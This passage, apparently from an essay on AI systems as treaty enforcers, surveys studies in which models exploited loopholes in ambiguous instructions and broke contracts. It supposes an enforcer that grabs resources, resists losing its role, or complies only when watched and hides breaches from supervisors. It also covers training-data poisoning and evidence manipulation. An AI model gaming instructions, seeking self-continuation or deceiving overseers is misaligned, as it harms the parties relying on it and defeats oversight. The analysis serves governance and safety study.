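Bias can enter through the words of the promise or through the question asked about them. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the question matters. It asked 15 AI language models whether the policy covered the loss in 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a satellite navigation system counts as a car "accessory". Each model answered nine versions of every question, with the policy and the facts unchanged. Some versions reversed the order of the answers, added the word "not", or asked whether the model agreed with a statement.

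Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict in all nine versions. When the researchers changed a statement from "John is covered" to "John is not covered" and asked a large version of Meta's Llama whether it agreed, the share of its verdicts in favour of coverage shifted by 44 percentage points. Three models gave the same answer to the plain question in all 138 disputes, which suggests they were ignoring the facts.

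These totals understate the consistency of GPT-4, the best model in the test. It gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine versions for 125 of the 138 disputes, and some versions contained double negatives that confuse people too. But it gave the same verdict in all nine versions for only five disputes, so a party that could choose the version could have obtained either verdict in the other 133. The settlement should therefore fix the question in advance, or require the enforcer to answer many versions and follow the majority.

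A promise can still be ambiguous after the question is fixed. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gave models a goal and an instruction that conflicted with it but could also be read in a way that suited the goal. In one experiment, a model had to keep as many objects as possible, such as gold rings, but also had to comply when a user asked for "some". One version of Llama handed over a single object in 318 of 480 trials. When asked separately what the user wanted, it always answered more than one.

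Another experiment used rules for a tax or a card game in the form "A and B or C", which can mean "(A and B) or C" or "A and (B or C)". Each rule appeared twice, with a different reading giving the better outcome each time, so a model that always chose the same reading would gain nothing on average. The larger and commercial models tended to switch to the reading that favored them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this more than the other commercial models, though far from every time. The tax results are hard to interpret because many models predicted that the government would prefer people to pay less. The card game did not have this problem, since the models correctly predicted that an opponent would want them to score fewer points.

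The settlement could easily contain a similar flaw. Suppose it lets the power take the trucks if the neighbour "has massed troops and threatened war or closed the border". The neighbour closes the border but does nothing else. An enforcer instructed to protect the power's interests could read the closure as sufficient by itself, while one working for the community could require massed troops as well. When the wording allowed only one reading, the larger models in Choi and colleagues' tests usually followed the rule even when it worked against their goal. Clearer drafting would therefore help, and so would an enforcer with no instruction to favour either side.

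AI systems may not be good at this drafting. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models negotiate and then carry out a catering contract over several weeks, with unpredictable prices, spoilage and delivery losses. Unless prompted, the models failed to add contingency clauses that could have improved the contract. In one highly unpredictable setting, only three of nine pairings agreed on terms that benefited both sides.

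### The facts

An enforcer that reads the promise perfectly can still reach the wrong decision if the power supplies its evidence. Suppose the enforcer knows that only about 15% of the power's claims are genuine, as in the invented example. The power's intelligence service then reports an invasion plan. The enforcer has learned that such reports accompany 90% of genuine threats and 10% of false alarms, so it calculates a 61% chance that the threat is genuine and allows release.

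The calculation is correct if the reports are honest. But if the power can also produce a convincing report for 90% of false alarms, a report is no evidence that the claim is true, and the enforcer will grant 90% of false claims. Opportunistic release would then occur in about 25.7% of periods, almost as often as if the power judged for itself. Using a hundred fresh copies of the enforcer would not help if the same intelligence service briefed them all.

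Legal work is especially exposed to this problem. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), which reviews security failures in AI agents, points out that in litigation the opposing party routinely writes part of the agent's input. If one filing contains an invented precedent, other agents may copy it into later filings even though nobody has tampered with those agents. Human lawyers provide some protection because someone must sign each filing and answer for it. The settlement could similarly require a named official to certify the evidence and face a penalty if it proved false, but the official would normally work for the power.

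### The training

The people who train an enforcer can influence its decisions without leaving a trace in the treaty. Suppose the power's officials label thousands of past border incidents as grave threats or routine exercises, and the enforcer learns from their labels. Even honest officials may slightly overrate threats when they want the assets, just as students who already knew their roles when they read a lawsuit favored their own side. The enforcer would learn this bias and apply it consistently. If the two sides then preserved the enforcer unchanged for fifty years, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest, they would preserve the bias too.

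Outsiders can also influence what a model learns. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a network of websites that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. It also cites tests in which leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. A power could flood the internet with articles that describe ordinary exercises as threats, and these articles would look to an enforcer like evidence of how states use the term. The settlement could limit the enforcer to authenticated records when it interprets the promise, but that would not undo what the model had learned in training.

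An enforcer's instructions matter as well as its training. In the catering experiment, Sajja and colleagues paired models with partners that kept their side of the contract, but the models still broke it in 16% to 90% of episodes. They did so about as often when the contract was easy to keep. When they were told not to break it, or given institutional incentives to comply, the rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, though they also earned much less. The experiment measured whether models kept a contract, not how they interpreted it, but it suggests that whoever writes the instructions can greatly change how well an enforcer protects the other side.

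A model may also favour text it wrote. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), a study of AI advice to Romanian legislators, had models assess the work of other models partly because research from 2024 had documented this preference. The power might therefore gain an advantage by drafting its claim with the same model that acts as enforcer. The 2024 research concerned the quality of text rather than disputes between two parties, so the size of any advantage is unknown. Having a different model rewrite both sides' submissions in a common style would be an easy precaution.

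### The power to amend

If the power can change the enforcer whenever it likes, the other safeguards last only until the enforcer makes an unwelcome decision. For example, if the enforcer refused to release the trucks on Monday, the power could retrain it on Tuesday and ask again on Wednesday, without changing the text of the promise.

The power could get a similar result without retraining if it controls how often fresh copies start. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of granting a false claim, independently of the others. If the power keeps discarding copies that refuse, it has about a 65% chance of finding one that agrees within ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Fresh copies protect against drift only if the agreement fixes how many to consult and requires every answer to be published.

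The power could also switch the enforcer off. *Treaty-Following AI* assumes that a government will, or should, be able to stop its agents at any moment, which is sensible if an agent malfunctions. If soldiers can still drive the trucks after the enforcer is off, the community again depends on a verdict that the power can ignore. But if the transport system cannot run without the enforcer, the power loses the use of that system by switching it off, much as it would forfeit a deposit.

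### An enforcer with goals of its own

If the power trains an enforcer to favour its side, the enforcer's bias is intended, but an enforcer might also act on goals that neither side gave it. Suppose the settlement puts the enforcer in charge of all transport during an emergency, and its training has accidentally made it seek control over more resources. It might then find a grave threat where the power's own generals see none. If it would instead lose its role once the promise ended, it might reject a genuine claim of emergency.

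This failure needs separate treatment because fixing it can worsen the other kind of bias. Better methods for making AI systems loyal would reduce the risk that the enforcer acts for itself, but they would also help a power build an enforcer that reliably takes that power's side, whereas the community needs one that is loyal to the agreement.

*Treaty-Following AI* warns that a disloyal agent might follow a treaty only while somebody is watching. As its legal reasoning improved, the agent might also justify a breach so skilfully that human supervisors could not find the flaw. Finnveden and colleagues are more optimistic, because testers at least as capable as the system should notice any clue that would let it recognise a test. The community's testers may well be less capable than the power's enforcer, but the power has reasons to help them, because it does not want an enforcer that disobeys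 both sides.

The experiments with gold rings and catering contracts provide little evidence of such goals, because the researchers gave the models objects to keep or profits to earn. As a precaution, the two sides can still give the enforcer as little as possible to gain. It should decide whether the power may borrow the trucks, but should not run them afterwards, and its appointment should end on a fixed date whatever it decides.

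### How far these results reach

Most of the models in these tests are old. Purushothama and colleagues used models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, none of which was trained to reason at length before answering. The newest commercial model Choi and colleagues tested came out in February 2025. Developers have since made much stronger models, so the exact rates are a poor guide to any enforcer a government might use.

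The direction of change is more informative. In the insurance disputes, only the largest models agreed even moderately with ordinary people's judgments, so better models may interpret words more sensibly and depend less on how a question is phrased. But exploiting a loophole also takes skill, because a model has to notice both readings and work out which one serves its goal. Larger models in one family did this more often in the card game. Several models trained in long reasoning did not exploit the loopholes, however, so greater ability does not automatically lead to more exploitation. The more recent catering results, from August 2026, still show frequent breaches of contract.

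These experiments also differ from an enforcer's work because no model had to judge a security threat or decide impartially between a promisor and a promisee. A more relevant test would adapt the lawsuit experiment by Babcock and colleagues. Researchers could give copies of one model the same file on a border crisis, tell each copy that it works for the power, the community or neither, and ask it to predict a court's ruling. The differences between the three groups' predictions would measure how far instructions alone influence a reading. Repeating the test with models from different builders would show some of the effect of training.

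Even a perfect result would not address two of the four ways bias can enter. A more capable enforcer may be better at detecting forged evidence, but it cannot examine a satellite image that nobody gives it, and its owner can still replace it.

### Joint training and inspection

The two sides could build the enforcer together. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* considers AI systems that cannot verify one another's promises, so they build a much more capable system to do it. If several builders of similar ability take part, they can be fairly confident that none of them has secretly biased the result. In the settlement, both sides could choose the training examples, label them separately and send disagreements to an outside panel.

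The community lacks the power's technical ability, however, so it would need a university or a rival state to work on its behalf. In a joint inspection, inspectors can confirm that the enforcer in use is an exact copy of the one both sides approved, but they cannot easily tell from its internal structure how it will rule in an unforeseen crisis. Leskelä notes that scientists have mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm and still largely fail to understand how they work together. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests random audits that compare an agent's legal judgments with those of a certified outside system. These audits would test behaviour directly but could miss a rare hidden flaw.

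A jointly built system may also cost more than the promise is worth. Leskelä worries about this even for highly advanced AI systems, and a small community with a few hundred trucks has much less to spend.

### Several enforcers from rival builders

The parties could instead use three enforcers from competing companies and follow the majority. If each grants 10% of false claims and makes mistakes independently, the majority grants only 2.8%. If each also recognises 80% of genuine claims, the majority recognises about 90%. This reduces both kinds of error, which changing a single enforcer's threshold could not do.

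But the companies may have trained their models on much the same text. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* warns that if they did, a model that monitors others may miss the failures they all share. Suppose all three enforcers wrongly grant the same 5% of false claims, and their other mistakes are independent. Each still grants 10% of false claims overall, but the majority now grants about 5.8%, about twice as many as if all their mistakes were independent. The power has good reason to look for claims that exploit the shared weakness.

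The enforcers should also decide before they see one another's answers. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which models abandoned correct answers after reading other models' reasoning, even when the more capable models were in the majority. If the parties divide the work among several agents, each may approve its own part of a seizure and leave the others to judge whether the whole is lawful. One enforcer should therefore have to rule on the complete operation.

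Rival companies may not be independent of the power. If all three hope for its military contracts or operate under its laws, the community should add an enforcer from a country the power does not control.

### Evidence from both sides

If the community can submit evidence too, the enforcer no longer depends on a single account. Each side could write its own summary, and fresh copies of the enforcer could read the two in different orders. The community might report that the supposed invasion force is mostly support staff, or that the same exercise happens every spring.

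An AI enforcer might also solve the problem of secret evidence. A copy could examine the informer's report on an isolated computer, publish only its decision and then be erased. The power could reveal its evidence without identifying the informer to any human outsider, and the enforcer might recognise genuine claims that a human arbiter would have to reject. Both sides would need to verify that the isolated copy was the enforcer they had approved, and that it could send out nothing except its decision.

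The community still could not rebut a report it had never seen. An isolated copy might detect contradictions in a forgery, but it could not question the informer or send someone to check the border. Giving both sides an equal right to submit evidence also does little to help the community, because the power has satellites and spies and the community may have only a few people with binoculars. The satellite companies and foreign analysts suggested earlier for the fixed trigger would therefore still be useful with an AI enforcer.

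### Amendment by joint consent

To address the override, Hall proposes an outside body that the company can neither dismiss nor overrule by rewriting its contract. His first step is a board of five to seven members that could delay the release of a new AI system by 90 days. The settlement could go further and require both sides' digital keys for any change to the enforcer. A foreign trustee could hold a spare key in case one side disappears.

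This would stop the power from retraining the enforcer after a defeat, at least while the power still needed the jointly controlled system. But the community could block changes that the power legitimately needed. If the enforcer did not treat a poisoned river as a threat, the community could refuse to approve an update or demand ruinous terms for approving it. Letting the trustee approve urgent changes would reduce this risk but give the trustee much of the arbiter's power.

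The parties could not forbid all changes either. An enforcer needs security fixes, and *Treaty-Following AI* points out that agents must keep up with any later agreements between the parties. But the power could present a change in the enforcer's reading of "grave threat" as routine maintenance. To guard against this, the parties could test every new version on a fixed set of hypothetical cases and require joint consent if any answer changed, although a skilful engineer might change only the enforcer's answers to cases outside that set.

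### A neutral reading of a one-sided clause

Even if all these remedies worked, they would not protect the community from a promise that lets the power decide whether its condition is met. Suppose the settlement lets the power take the assets "if it considers that a grave threat exists". Both sides train the enforcers, three rival companies build them, and nobody can change them alone. If the cabinet then declares that it considers that such a threat exists, the enforcers will correctly conclude that the condition is met and release the trucks, unless they find evidence that the declaration is dishonest. Under a reinforced clause, they would release the trucks without checking whether the declaration was honest.

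In that case the community might be worse off with a neutral enforcer than with the power's ordinary officials, because some officials might have hesitated to carry out the order.
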